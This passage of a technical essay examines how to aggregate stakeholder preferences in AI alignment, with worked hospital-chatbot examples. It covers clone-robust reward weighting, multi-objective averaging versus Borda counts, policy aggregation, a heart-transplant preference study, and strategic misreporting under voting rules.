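Σ_j λ_j Σ_a′ P_j(a,a′) w_j(a′)

Suppose the patients judge every answer against A, while the pharmacists and lawyers judge every answer against C. The averaged vector has 0.6 on A and 0.4 on C, and with the pooled P it gives A and B 0.54 each. If we score each group's ranking against that group's own benchmark and then combine the scores, A gets 0.30, C gets 0.20 and B gets 0.15, so A and B no longer tie and C overtakes B. A vector can represent a stakeholder in this fuller sense only together with that stakeholder's own preferences, which a data set of only pooled comparisons doesn't contain.

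### Averages and worst cases

If nobody can agree on w, one option is to average over W. Another is to plan for the worst vector in W, but the result then depends on how "worst" is defined.

One possible rule is to pick the option whose lowest score is highest. A never scores below 0.50, whereas B can fall to 0.40 and C to 0.25, so A wins, as it does under the equal average. This rule always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one and W includes every single-opponent vector, because such a winner never scores below 0.50 and any option that loses a majority contest scores below 0.50 against the option that beats it.

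Suk and Agarwal's regret depends on the shortfall instead, which changes the order of the options. A is 0.15 behind the best option when the opponent is C. B is never more than 0.10 behind, and C can be 0.35 behind, so B is the safest single choice. Choosing randomly between A (40% of the time) and B (60%) does better, with an expected shortfall of 0.06 whichever opponent has all the weight. No strategy can guarantee a smaller expected shortfall, so a hospital that knew P perfectly could still lose 0.06 a round because it didn't know w.

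The elimination rule would probably favour B too. With all three single-opponent vectors in W, A trails B by 0.15 under one vector and leads by 0.10 under the other two. The larger gap usually becomes clear sooner, so the algorithm would tend to drop A, the Borda and Condorcet winner. B would then be safe because the algorithm compares it only with surviving rivals. Suk and Agarwal's guarantee for unknown weights avoids this situation by requiring one option that does best against every opponent. The hospital has no such option, since B does better than A against C.

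One clear advantage of the worst case over the average is that it doesn't change when a vector in W is repeated. This matters when W has one vector per option, because duplicating an option also duplicates its vector.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose someone adds a second wording of C to the hospital's list, and all stakeholders are indifferent between the two wordings. If each option's comparison with itself counts as 0.5, A's total is now 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.3. B's is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.4, so B wins. Each wording of C totals 1.65.

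Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and the new option is far from winning. But the two wordings of C now make up half of the opponents instead of a third, which is above the 40% at which B overtakes A. Someone who wanted B to win could therefore make that happen without voting, by adding a second wording of C.

Near-duplicates like this are common in language model training. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas, with variations in phrasing, order and length. When the opponents come from such a sample, the sample also determines w, and the number of versions of an answer reflects the sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences. A model that often refers people to a pharmacist would put a lot of weight on C before any annotator had seen a pair.

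Splitting C's original weight between its two versions solves the problem. With one third each on A and B and one sixth on each version of C, the scores return to 0.567, 0.550 and 0.383, and A wins again. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a measure over options for the same purpose in votes among moral theories. Switching to another voting rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Maximal lotteries, which choose at random among options, ignore exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that they can still change when someone adds a near-copy.

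### Reweighting the training loss

Real answers aren't labeled to show which ones are versions of the same thing. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) build the correction into reward model training. They represent each answer as a point in space, usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so isolated answers get more weight than those in crowded areas.

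Their example uses a unit square with answers at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 respectively. Adding a near-duplicate of the last answer at (0.9,1) reduces the first two weights slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The remaining weight is split very unevenly, with 0.025 for the original and 0.395 for the near-duplicate. Together they have 0.42, up from the original's 0.375, and this increase shrinks towards zero as the near-duplicate moves closer to the original.

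The new training loss multiplies the penalty for each pair by the weights of both answers:

L(r) = −Σ_{x,y} w(x) w(y) P(x,y) ln σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (c/2) Σ_x w(x) r(x)²

Here r(x) is the reward for answer x, σ is the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model, and c sets the strength of a second penalty that keeps rewards from growing too large. If all the weights are equal, this is the standard loss up to scale. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the rewards minimising the weighted loss rank answers by Σ_y w(y)P(x,y), which is Suk and Agarwal's b(x,w) with the weights taken from the geometry of the answers.

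In the hospital example, if c is negligible and C's reward is set to zero, the standard loss gives A a reward of 0.77 and B a reward of 0.70. Adding the second wording of C changes these rewards to 0.68 and 0.78, which reverses their order. Splitting C's weight evenly between the two wordings restores the original rewards.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if, when an added answer is close enough to an existing one, the two receive arbitrarily similar rewards and every existing reward changes by an arbitrarily small amount. This is stricter than requiring the winner to stay the same. They prove that the standard loss fails this requirement and that the reweighted loss meets it, provided that the data reflect the true preference shares for every pair and each annotator's underlying reward changes smoothly across the space.

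The proof also relies on annotators choosing almost at random between answers they value almost equally, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Suppose someone adds a copy of B with one spelling mistake, and every stakeholder always picks the clean version over the copy. Even if the two versions share B's original weight equally, the clean version's score rises from 0.550 to 0.633, overtaking A, which stays at 0.567. Reweighting protects against copies that people can't tell apart, or don't care to, but a deliberately inferior copy can still change which answer wins.

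Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but those that mentioned art scored highest once the researchers added near-duplicates. With the reweighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The researchers built the data to show the problem, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs in practice. The experiment went beyond the theorem in one respect, because each description appeared in only one comparison, as usually happens in real training. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers before fitting, to get more comparisons for each group.

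The method also requires someone to choose the space and a distance measure. Procaccia and colleagues show that their loss approximates the standard loss on data covering every point in the space, with the nearest available answer standing in for each missing one. Every region of the space therefore counts in proportion to its size, whether or not anyone would want an answer from it. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the main task is now to specify when two answers are close, rather than to detect duplicates.

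That specification can decide the winner. If the hospital's answers lie on a line, with A at 0, C at 1 and B at a point s between them, then C is the nearest answer for everything beyond the midpoint between B and C, so its weight is (1 − s)/2. This exceeds 40% when s is below 0.2. An embedding that mainly tracks wording might put B close to A, since both state the dose, and B would then win. An embedding that mainly tracks caution might put B close to C, since both guard against drug interactions, and A would win. The same votes can therefore give either the patients or the pharmacists their first choice, depending on the embedding.

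## Stakeholders as weight vectors over objectives

So far every stakeholder has come with a ranking ready-made. In practice, people often rank options by how well they do on several objectives, some of which matter more to them than others. If f(x) lists option x's marks on the objectives and v_j is stakeholder j's objective weight vector, the stakeholder's score for x is

v_j · f(x) = Σ_k v_jk f_k(x)

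so each mark is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. Two stakeholders can agree on every mark and still rank the options in opposite orders.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call a system fully pluralistic if it has shared objectives, a separate utility function for each stakeholder and a rule for combining those functions. They knew of no such system but pointed to PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models whose participants also rated how important they found attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity. These ratings are enough to build a weight vector for each person, but how to use the vectors remains an open question.

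### Average the vectors or count the rankings

Suppose the hospital has four versions of its chatbot and scores each out of ten for speed and for safety. Version X answers instantly but checks nothing, so f(X) = (10, 0). Version Y checks everything but is very slow, so f(Y) = (0, 10). Version Z is a compromise at (4.5, 4.5), and version D is slightly worse than Z on both objectives, at (4, 4). The patients have a stakeholder weight of 0.55 and the vector (0.9, 0.1), and the pharmacists have a stakeholder weight of 0.45 and the vector (0.1, 0.9).

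One procedure averages the two vectors using the stakeholder weights, which gives (0.54, 0.46), and picks the version that scores highest under that average. The other has each group rank the versions by its own vector and adds up the weighted Borda points. The patients rank them X, Z, D, Y, and the pharmacists rank them Y, Z, D, X.

| Version | Patients' score | Pharmacists' score | Score under the averaged vector | Weighted Borda score |
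|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 5.4 | 1.65 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 4.6 | 1.35 |
| Z | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.00 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

Averaging picks X, while Borda picks Z. No weighted sum of the objectives can select Z. If speed has weight p and safety has weight 1 − p, X scores 10p and Y scores 10(1 − p), and one of these is always at least 5.

Averaging also erases the disagreement, as it did with comparison vectors, and the hospital gets a chatbot chosen using a weight vector that nobody holds. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a single utility function for everyone may represent average preferences and neglect minority views. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with nearly the same numbers, where giving two users utilities of 10 and 0 scores higher under equal weights than giving them 4 each.

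Still, X may be the right answer if the scores measure real benefit on a common scale. In that case X produces more benefit than Z, and the Borda count discards that information.

### Units

Suppose the safety team starts marking out of 20 instead of 10, so that f(Y) becomes (0, 20) and f(Z) becomes (4.5, 9). The chatbots haven't changed, but under the averaged vector X still scores 5.4, while Y now scores 9.2 and Z scores 6.57, so the hospital switches from its fastest version to its safest. Stretching the safety scale by 18% would have been enough to cause the switch. Both groups' rankings stay the same, and so does the Borda result.

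Rankings aren't always this robust. If the team marked safety out of 100, the patients would score Y at 10 and X at 9, and both groups would put Y first.

When safety marks double, each mark represents half as much safety, so each group should halve its safety weight. With that correction, no group's ranking changes, whatever the units. Averaging still has a problem because people usually rescale vectors so that the weights sum to 1. The patients' corrected vector, (0.9, 0.05), becomes (0.947, 0.053), and the pharmacists', (0.1, 0.45), becomes (0.182, 0.818). Averaging these gives X 6.03, Y 7.94 and Z 6.29, so Y wins again. The rescaling divides the patients' scores by 0.95 and the pharmacists' by 0.55, which has the same effect as raising the pharmacists' share of the vote from 45% to 59%.

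Doubling all of one person's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for that person, so an observer can't infer the scale of someone's rewards from their behavior. Adding up several people's rewards requires knowing that scale, but using each person's ranking of policies does not. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) treat this as the main reason to avoid sums.

### The menu

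The Borda count has a different weakness, because its winner can change when an option is removed. If the hospital deletes version D, X scores 1.10, Z scores 1.00 and Y scores 0.90, so X wins.

Adding D to the list helps Z, just as the misspelled copy of an answer helped the clean version. Z beats D on both objectives, so both groups rank it above D and Z gains a full point, while X gains only the patients' 0.55. Z then wins unless one group holds more than two thirds of the vote, whereas without D a group needs only a bare majority to get its favourite. Under the averaged vector, X scores 5.4 with or without D.

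The result of averaging depends on the units used, and the result of a Borda count depends on which options are ranked. A hospital therefore needs to fix the scales or the list of options, for whichever method it uses, before anyone sees the results.

Z's win also depends on the hospital committing to one version. If it flipped a coin between X and Y for each conversation, it would average 5 on both objectives and beat Z on both. Z is Pareto optimal among the four versions, since none of the others improves one objective without worsening the other, but it stops being so once the hospital can randomise. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies must be deterministic, and note that they can reach all of them when policies may be random. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective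 Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the geometric reason for one standard setting, which is that the results random policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Z lies in a dent that exists only when the hospital can't randomise.

A coin flip between X and Y may be a poor compromise, because a patient who gets X and suffers a drug interaction gains nothing from the next patient getting Y. Fan and colleagues raise this objection to policies that are fair on average across many episodes but unfair in each one. They prefer to maximise the expected Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the users' utilities in each episode. If we use the stakeholder weights as exponents, X scores 3.35, Y 2.69 and D 4.00, and the coin flip has an expected score of 3.02. Z scores highest at 4.50, whether or not D is an option.

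Multiplying one group's scores by a constant multiplies every version's Nash welfare by the same factor, so the winner doesn't change. Moving the zero point can change the winner. If the hospital marked from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, X would score 14.9 and Z 14.5. Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, even approximately.

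### Voting over infinitely many policies

Voters comparing four chatbots have only four options to rank, but a system that acts over time has far more possible policies. Alamdari and colleagues work out how to run a Borda count over all of them.

The setting is a Markov decision process, in which a system picks an action in each state, and the state and action determine the probabilities for the next state. The stakeholders agree on how the system behaves but have different reward functions. There are too many policies to list and rank. The environment in the experiments has only 243 states and six actions, but this allows about 10^189 deterministic policies, not counting the random ones.

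They describe a policy instead by how often it takes each action in each state. The policy's value to a stakeholder is its expected return, which is the sum of each frequency times the stakeholder's reward for that state and action. This is v_j · f(x) again, with the frequencies as f(x) and the stakeholder's reward function as v_j. The achievable lists of frequencies form a convex polytope.

Instead of counting the options ranked below a policy, Alamdari and colleagues measure the volume of the part of the polytope that a stakeholder likes less than that policy, and divide by the total volume. The result is the chance that the stakeholder prefers this policy to one drawn uniformly at random from the polytope. A policy's Borda score is the sum of these shares over stakeholders. With stakeholder weights, it becomes

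B(π) = Σ_j λ_j F_j(J_j(π))

where J_j(π) is stakeholder j's return from policy π and F_j is the share of the polytope that gives j no more than that. Multiplying a stakeholder's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves F_j(J_j(π)) unchanged. In the terms used earlier for comparison weights, w is now uniform over the polytope.

The result still depends on the set of policies being compared. Suppose a hospital has one state and two actions, X and Y, so that a policy is just the probability of using X and the polytope is a line. Patients, who have weight 0.55, prefer X, and pharmacists, who have weight 0.45, prefer Y. If a policy uses X 55% of the time, patients prefer it to 55% of the policies on the line and pharmacists prefer it to 45%, so its weighted score is 0.505. Always using X scores higher, at 0.55.

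Adding Z as a third action turns the line of policies into a triangle. Always using X still scores 0.55. But patients now prefer the 55:45 mixture of X and Y to 64% of the policies, and pharmacists prefer it to 46%, because Z adds many policies that both groups like less than the mixture. The mixture's score rises to 0.56, the highest of any policy, so adding Z makes it the winner even though it never uses Z.

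### What the count costs to compute

Nobody knows whether an exact Borda winner can be found efficiently. Alamdari and colleagues suspect it cannot, and they offer three workarounds. Plurality, where a policy gets a vote only from stakeholders for whom it is the best possible policy, is hard even to approximate well.

The problem is easiest when the winning policy gives every stakeholder at least their most common return, where F_j rises fastest. Above that point each F_j flattens out, so the total has a single peak that standard convex optimisation can find. Otherwise, the method rounds returns to a grid and uses a mixed-integer solver, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each stakeholder reaches each level. The resulting policy scores at least as well as the best rounded one, but its score isn't guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the true maximum.

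A weaker guarantee always holds, because any flat cut through the centre of mass of a polytope leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. The policy at the centre therefore ranks above at least 37% of all policies for every stakeholder. Since each stakeholder can contribute at most 100%, this policy has at least 37% of the highest possible Borda score. The centre doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the researchers search for the policy that ranks above the largest possible share of policies for all stakeholders at once, which they call max-quantile.

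They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check at most one of five warehouses at a time. Unchecked warehouses drift from normal to risky, and then to an incident. In one set-up, five stakeholders each cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten stakeholders each cared about a random subset. The table gives averages over ten random instances of each set-up. A lower Gini index means a more equal outcome, and a higher Nash welfare is better.

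| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 10 stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total return | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Borda looks excellent here, especially for a rule that doesn't aim at equality. But the researchers gave the stakeholders penalties on very different scales, then judged the outcomes after rescaling everyone's returns to between 0 and 1. The rule that maximises the total of the original returns was bound to do badly, since it favours whoever has the biggest numbers. Maximising the total of the rescaled returns would have been a fairer comparison, but they didn't include it. The results show that ignoring differences in scale leads to worse outcomes,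 but not whether voting handles those differences better than rescaling does.

Sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the volumes took up to two hours, and each rule then ran in under ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of stakeholders, states and actions would need better algorithms, and a language model is well beyond that scale.

### Averaging people's priorities for heart transplants

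The most developed recent example with real people, by contrast, is *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people what they want from the US system for allocating donor hearts, averaged the answers and trained an allocation policy to maximise the result.

Respondents compared pairs of outcomes for the whole system, such as more life years per heart against fewer deaths on the waiting list. An algorithm used about 40 comparisons from each person to narrow down their vector of weights over six objectives. The vectors correctly predicted 76% of ten further answers from each respondent, or 80% leaving out pairs that respondents called too close to decide. Language models that were also given the respondents' written explanations did no better.

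The table shows the average weights, with standard deviations in brackets, and how three policies performed in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019.

| Objective | Average weight | Current rules | Life years only | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
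| Transplant within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles each heart travels | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |

Measured by the averaged vector, the current rules achieve 66% of what a planner with perfect foresight could, and the new policy achieves 95%. The gain is impressive, but it is a weak test of averaging as a way to settle disagreements. The new policy beats the current rules on everything except distance, which hardly anyone cared about, so it would rank higher under almost any method of combining the vectors. Giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years already achieves 92%.

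The method could affect the choice between the new policy and the life-years policy. The new policy yields slightly fewer life years but does more for disadvantaged patients, and the spread of the weights suggests that respondents would split over this trade-off. The standard deviation of the weight on hard-to-match patients is larger than its mean, so a few respondents probably cared a great deal about these patients and most hardly at all. It would be easy to rank the policies by each of the 26 weight vectors and count Borda points.

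Zilberstein and colleagues had good reasons to average the respondents' weight vectors. Optimising for the average vector maximises the respondents' average utility, and averaging doesn't amplify errors in the individual vectors. The average vector also doesn't depend on a fixed list of policies, so it can be used to score future policies as medicine and the supply of hearts change, whereas a Borda count would need a new list each time.

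The average depends on how the weights are scaled, and the researchers acknowledge that averaging requires a common normalisation. They give every vector a length of 1, meaning that the squares of its weights sum to 1. Someone who cares equally about all six objectives then puts a total weight of 2.45 into the average, while someone who cares about only one puts in 1. Each respondent's influence also depends on the ranges chosen for the objectives, such as 5 to 22 for life years and 50% to 100% for waiting-list survival, just as re-marking safety changed the pharmacists' influence.

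These vectors represent 26 respondents from academic communities, 14 of whom had doctorates. The researchers dropped the answers of another 22 people who quit partway through.

### Setting targets instead of weights

Both procedures so far start from a fixed vector for each stakeholder. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, avoid fixing one weighting. People compare options on one criterion at a time, which gives a pairwise preference share for each criterion. Someone then specifies a target set of acceptable combinations of shares. One example requires at least 40% on both comfort and speed, and another requires at least 30% on each and 90% in total.

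The Blackwell winner is the policy, possibly random, that against its worst opponent comes closest to the target set. It is named after David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs at once in the 1950s. With a single criterion and a target of one half, it is a maximal lottery.

Suppose everyone at the hospital agrees which versions are faster and which are safer, and the target is 40% on both criteria against every rival. X gets 0% on safety against Y, so it misses by 40 points. Z also misses by 40, because it gets 0% on speed against X. An even mixture of X and Y gets 25% in its worst comparison, because it ties with its opponent half the time and loses the other half. It therefore misses by 15 points, and no other version or mixture does better. Marking safety out of 20 or deleting D wouldn't change this.

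The hospital now makes the judgment about trade-offs when it chooses the target set. If it lowers the safety target to 30%, the winner uses X 60% of the time. The calculation doesn't use the patients' or the pharmacists' weight vectors, so the two groups would have to argue about the target instead. Bhatia and colleagues prove that this approach is strictly more general than weighting, because every weighting of the criteria corresponds to some target set, but some target sets produce a winner that no weighting singles out.

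The researchers tested the method on self-driving policies. Fifty people compared five policies overall and on criteria such as aggressiveness, speed and collision risk. Policy C won the overall comparison and also won under all nine weightings the researchers tried. They had chosen two target sets in advance, and each produced a random mixture of the five policies. A second group of 41 people then compared the mixtures with C. One mixture beat C with 66% of the vote, and the other lost to C with 29%.

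Using a target set can therefore produce a result people like better than any of those weightings produced, but it can also produce a worse one. The evidence for the success is fairly thin, since correcting for the two attempts would double the reported p-value of 0.03 to about 0.06. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether choosing a good target set can be automated.

*Back to Blackwell* (2026) extends the idea to language models, where the relevant criteria can differ from one prompt to the next. Speed and safety might both matter when a user asks for a drug dose, and neither might matter when a user asks for a poem. This requires a judge that compares responses on each criterion separately. A dataset that pools helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which is which can't supply those comparisons.

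## Majority, compromise and strategic reporting

With stakeholder weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, the Borda count selects answer B for the hospital. Yet stakeholders with 55% of the vote prefer A to both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner but loses. People have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether this is a fault in the rule. Much of the modern debate uses axioms, which are conditions that a voting rule should meet whatever ballots people cast.

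### What singles out the Borda count

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1974 that only the Borda count satisfies a certain set of four axioms. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, list them as neutrality, reinforcement, cancellation and faithfulness.

Neutrality means that the rule treats the options alike. If every voter swaps A and C on the ballot, A and C swap places in the result. Reinforcement means that if two groups of voters, such as two hospital sites, vote separately and B wins in both, B must also win when they pool their ballots.

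Cancellation requires all options to tie if every pairwise comparison is a tie. For example, if one voter ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, they disagree about every pair, so all three options must tie. Plurality fails this test because A and C each get one first-place vote and B gets none. Faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.

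As Maskin (2024) recounts in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Young later showed that a rule that satisfies reinforcement and neutrality and treats voters alike must give a fixed number of points for each place. If first place earns x points, second y and last z, the two voters with opposite rankings together give x + z points each to A and C, and 2y to B. Cancellation requires these totals to be equal, so y must be halfway between x and z. Borda had simply assumed these equal steps. Faithfulness requires x to be larger than z.

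Maskin reaches the same rule by modifying Arrow's independence condition, under which the collective order of two options depends only on which one each voter prefers. Maskin's version also lets that order depend on how many other options each voter places between them.

The modified condition is still strict enough to exclude plurality. In Maskin's example, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality. If the 25% move Rubio from first to last, Kasich wins. No voter ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich before or after the change, so the condition requires the order of those two to stay the same. With 100 voters, the Borda count puts Kasich 20 points ahead of Trump both times.

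Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition and several milder ones. The milder conditions require the rule to accept any rankings and to treat all voters alike and all options alike. An option that rises on some ballots must not fall in the result. If several groups produce the same ranking, its top option must also come first when the groups merge. A tiny shift in vote shares must not overturn a clear result.

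The requirement about merging groups matters with three options, because *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for that case that are far from Borda's but meet the modified condition and most of the others. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that, with four or more options and a finite electorate, the modified condition and equal treatment of voters and options leave only the Borda count, its reverse and a permanent tie. Unanimity then eliminates the last two. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite electorates with an axiom that limits how sensitive the rule is to small changes in preferences.

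Unequal stakeholder weights violate anonymity, the requirement that the result stay the same when voters trade rankings. If the patients and the lawyers trade rankings but keep their weights of 0.55 and 0.20, C scores 1.35, B scores 1.25 and A scores 0.40, so C wins instead of B. Maskin notes that the weighted count meets all the other conditions. *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs* shows that even a weaker form of anonymity, under which blocs may differ but individual voters must have equivalent roles, requires a Borda-type rule to use equal weights.

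Whether a weighted count treats people unequally depends on who the voters are. If the weights represent 55 patients, 25 pharmacists and 20 lawyers with one vote each, every person counts the same. Anonymity between persons fails only if one person's vote counts for more than another's, such as a pharmacist's for more than a patient's. Maskin regards anonymity as natural in political elections but not everywhere, since shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own.

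### The majority that loses

B leads A by 0.15 in the hospital. The patients put A one place above B, which is worth 0.55 to A. The lawyers put B one place above A, which is worth 0.20 to B. The pharmacists put B two places above A, with C in between, so their weight of 0.25 counts twice and is worth 0.50 to B. If it counted only once, A would win by 0.55 to 0.45. The dispute about this case is therefore about whether the pharmacists' preference should count double.

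Defenders of Borda say that a wider gap in a ranking should count for more because it carries information about strength of preference, which a majority vote discards. Maskin makes this claim precise by considering an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the options. If a voter ranks a third option between A and B, the observer should expect a larger gap in value between A and B than if the voter ranks it above or below both. For example, if three values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected values from highest to lowest are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. Neighbours are 0.25 apart on average, and the top and bottom are 0.50 apart.

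A critic can accept the mathematics but still reject the assumption. The hospital knows something about its options, and a list of answers from a language model often contains near-duplicates, so an option ranked between two others may mean very little. The result is also an average over possible voters, and these pharmacists may care only slightly about the question. Asking them how much they care doesn't easily solve this. Maskin argues that one can check a ranking by offering someone a choice, but no comparable experiment verifies how strongly they feel, and people who report numbers have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options.

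Even if places reveal strength of preference, the points also have to be comparable between people. Under the Borda count, one voter who puts B two places above A offsets two voters who put A one place above B. Maskin points out that no single axiom of his contains such comparisons, and that they emerge only from all the axioms together. Patients who reject the comparison would have to say which axiom they reject. They could choose the modified independence condition, because it permits a rule to use the number of places between two options and they need not agree that a rule should.

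The critics' main argument starts from votes between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds positively to changes of mind. A would win a majority vote against either rival. If the hospital launched its chatbot with B and then held a referendum on switching to A, it would have to switch. If it had dropped C from the list at the start, the Borda count would also have picked A, even though C was never a serious contender, since 80% of the vote prefers B to C.

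Defenders answer that C is not irrelevant. Maskin represents an absent option as one that everybody ranks last, and in that case A leads B by 1.55 to 1.45. When the lawyers move C to the top of their ranking, A's lead remains 0.10. A falls 0.15 behind only when the pharmacists move C between B and A. So C changes the winner only through the pharmacists' ballot, the one where defenders think C's position is evidence about A and B. Critics will say that the pharmacists preferred B to A all along.

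Defenders of Borda also argue that the Condorcet winner can change when voters who seem to cancel out join the electorate. Suppose there are 11 patients, 5 pharmacists and 4 lawyers, the same proportions as before. A beats B by 11 votes to 9. Nine nurses then join them. Three rank the answers B, A, C, three rank them A, C, B, and three rank them C, B, A. Each answer gets three first, three second and three last places from the nurses, who would produce a three-way tie on their own. With the nurses included, B beats A by 15 to 14 and C by 19 to 10, so B becomes the Condorcet winner. Each Borda total rises by nine points, so the Borda order stays the same.

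The mathematician Donald Saari, who defends the Borda count on geometric grounds, holds that balanced cycles like this one should cancel. The example also shows that rules that always elect the Condorcet winner conflict with reinforcement. A wins among the original 20 voters and ties for first among the nurses, but loses when they vote together. A supporter of majority rule can reply that six of the nine nurses prefer B to A, so their votes cancel overall but not on the choice between A and B, which is the one that matters. The philosopher Mathias Risse argued in 2005 that Saari's case fails, but also that neither camp has arguments that would convince the other. The example illustrates this disagreement, since it is a problem for majority rule only if one already thinks the nurses' votes should cancel.

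B can also be defended as a compromise, since none of the three groups ranks it last, while 45% of the vote ranks A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options, and note the classic complaint that it therefore favours bland responses. Suppose the hospital adds answer D, which politely points to the leaflet in the box, and every group ranks it second. With four options, D wins with 2.00 despite having no first-place rankings, ahead of A with 1.65, B with 1.50 and C with 0.85.

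When everyone has to use the same chatbot, an answer that everybody can accept has merit, and this defence doesn't require a theory of how far apart the ranks are. The defence is weaker when people can accept an answer only because it gives little information. For example, the patients asked for a dose, but under D a rule designed to find common ground would select an answer that tells them to read the leaflet.

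### Voting against a second choice

So far everyone has ranked the answers honestly. The patients, however, can see that B is the only thing standing between them and A. Suppose patients with a total weight of s move B below C and report A, C, B. Each of them takes a point from B and gives it to C, so the scores become

A = 1.10

B = 1.25 − s

C = 0.65 + s

| Weight of patients who demote B | A | B | C | Winner |
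|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | A |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 1.15 | C |

A overtakes B once s passes 0.15, and C overtakes A once s passes 0.45. Misreporting therefore works if between 27% and 82% of the patients do it. If all of them do, C, the option they like least, wins with a score of 1.20. The patients need to coordinate, or guess well how many others will report honestly.

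The other groups can respond by misreporting too. If s is 0.30 and the lawyers notice, they can report B, C, A, putting B above their own favourite. B then rises to 1.15 and beats A again. The lawyers prefer this outcome, so they have a reason to misreport. The ballots may then reflect the groups' guesses more than their views on painkillers.

No ordinary voting rule completely removes the incentive to misreport preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to any rule that picks a single winner from rankings without using chance, accepts every possible ranking and allows at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting.

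Rules still differ in when these situations arise. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner would choose A here, so the patients would have no reason to lie, and nothing the other groups reported could stop A from winning. With equal weights, B is the Condorcet winner, but the lawyers could create a majority cycle by reporting C, A, B instead of C, B, A. Their favourite, C, might then win, depending on how the rule breaks cycles. For the Borda count with three options, Maskin cites a result that honesty is always safe essentially only if voters must choose among the three rankings of a single cycle, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Under that restriction, the patients could not submit A, C, B.

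The hospital's numbers are therefore a counterexample to the claim that Lark, which selects AI-written plans by the same weighted formula, is robust to strategic manipulation. Ranking a long list of plans makes the problem worse. Before multiplying by the voter's weight, moving a rival from second place to last takes one point from it when there are three options and eight points when there are ten. Each plan that moves up in the longer list still gains only one point, so there is much less risk of accidentally electing a terrible plan.

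Lark's simulated stakeholders have no interests of their own, but the people who write their descriptions may. A serious test would search for misreports that benefit the people making them and measure the gain. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that, in the related field of learned auctions, a weak search can miss the most beneficial misreport and make a system look safer than it is.

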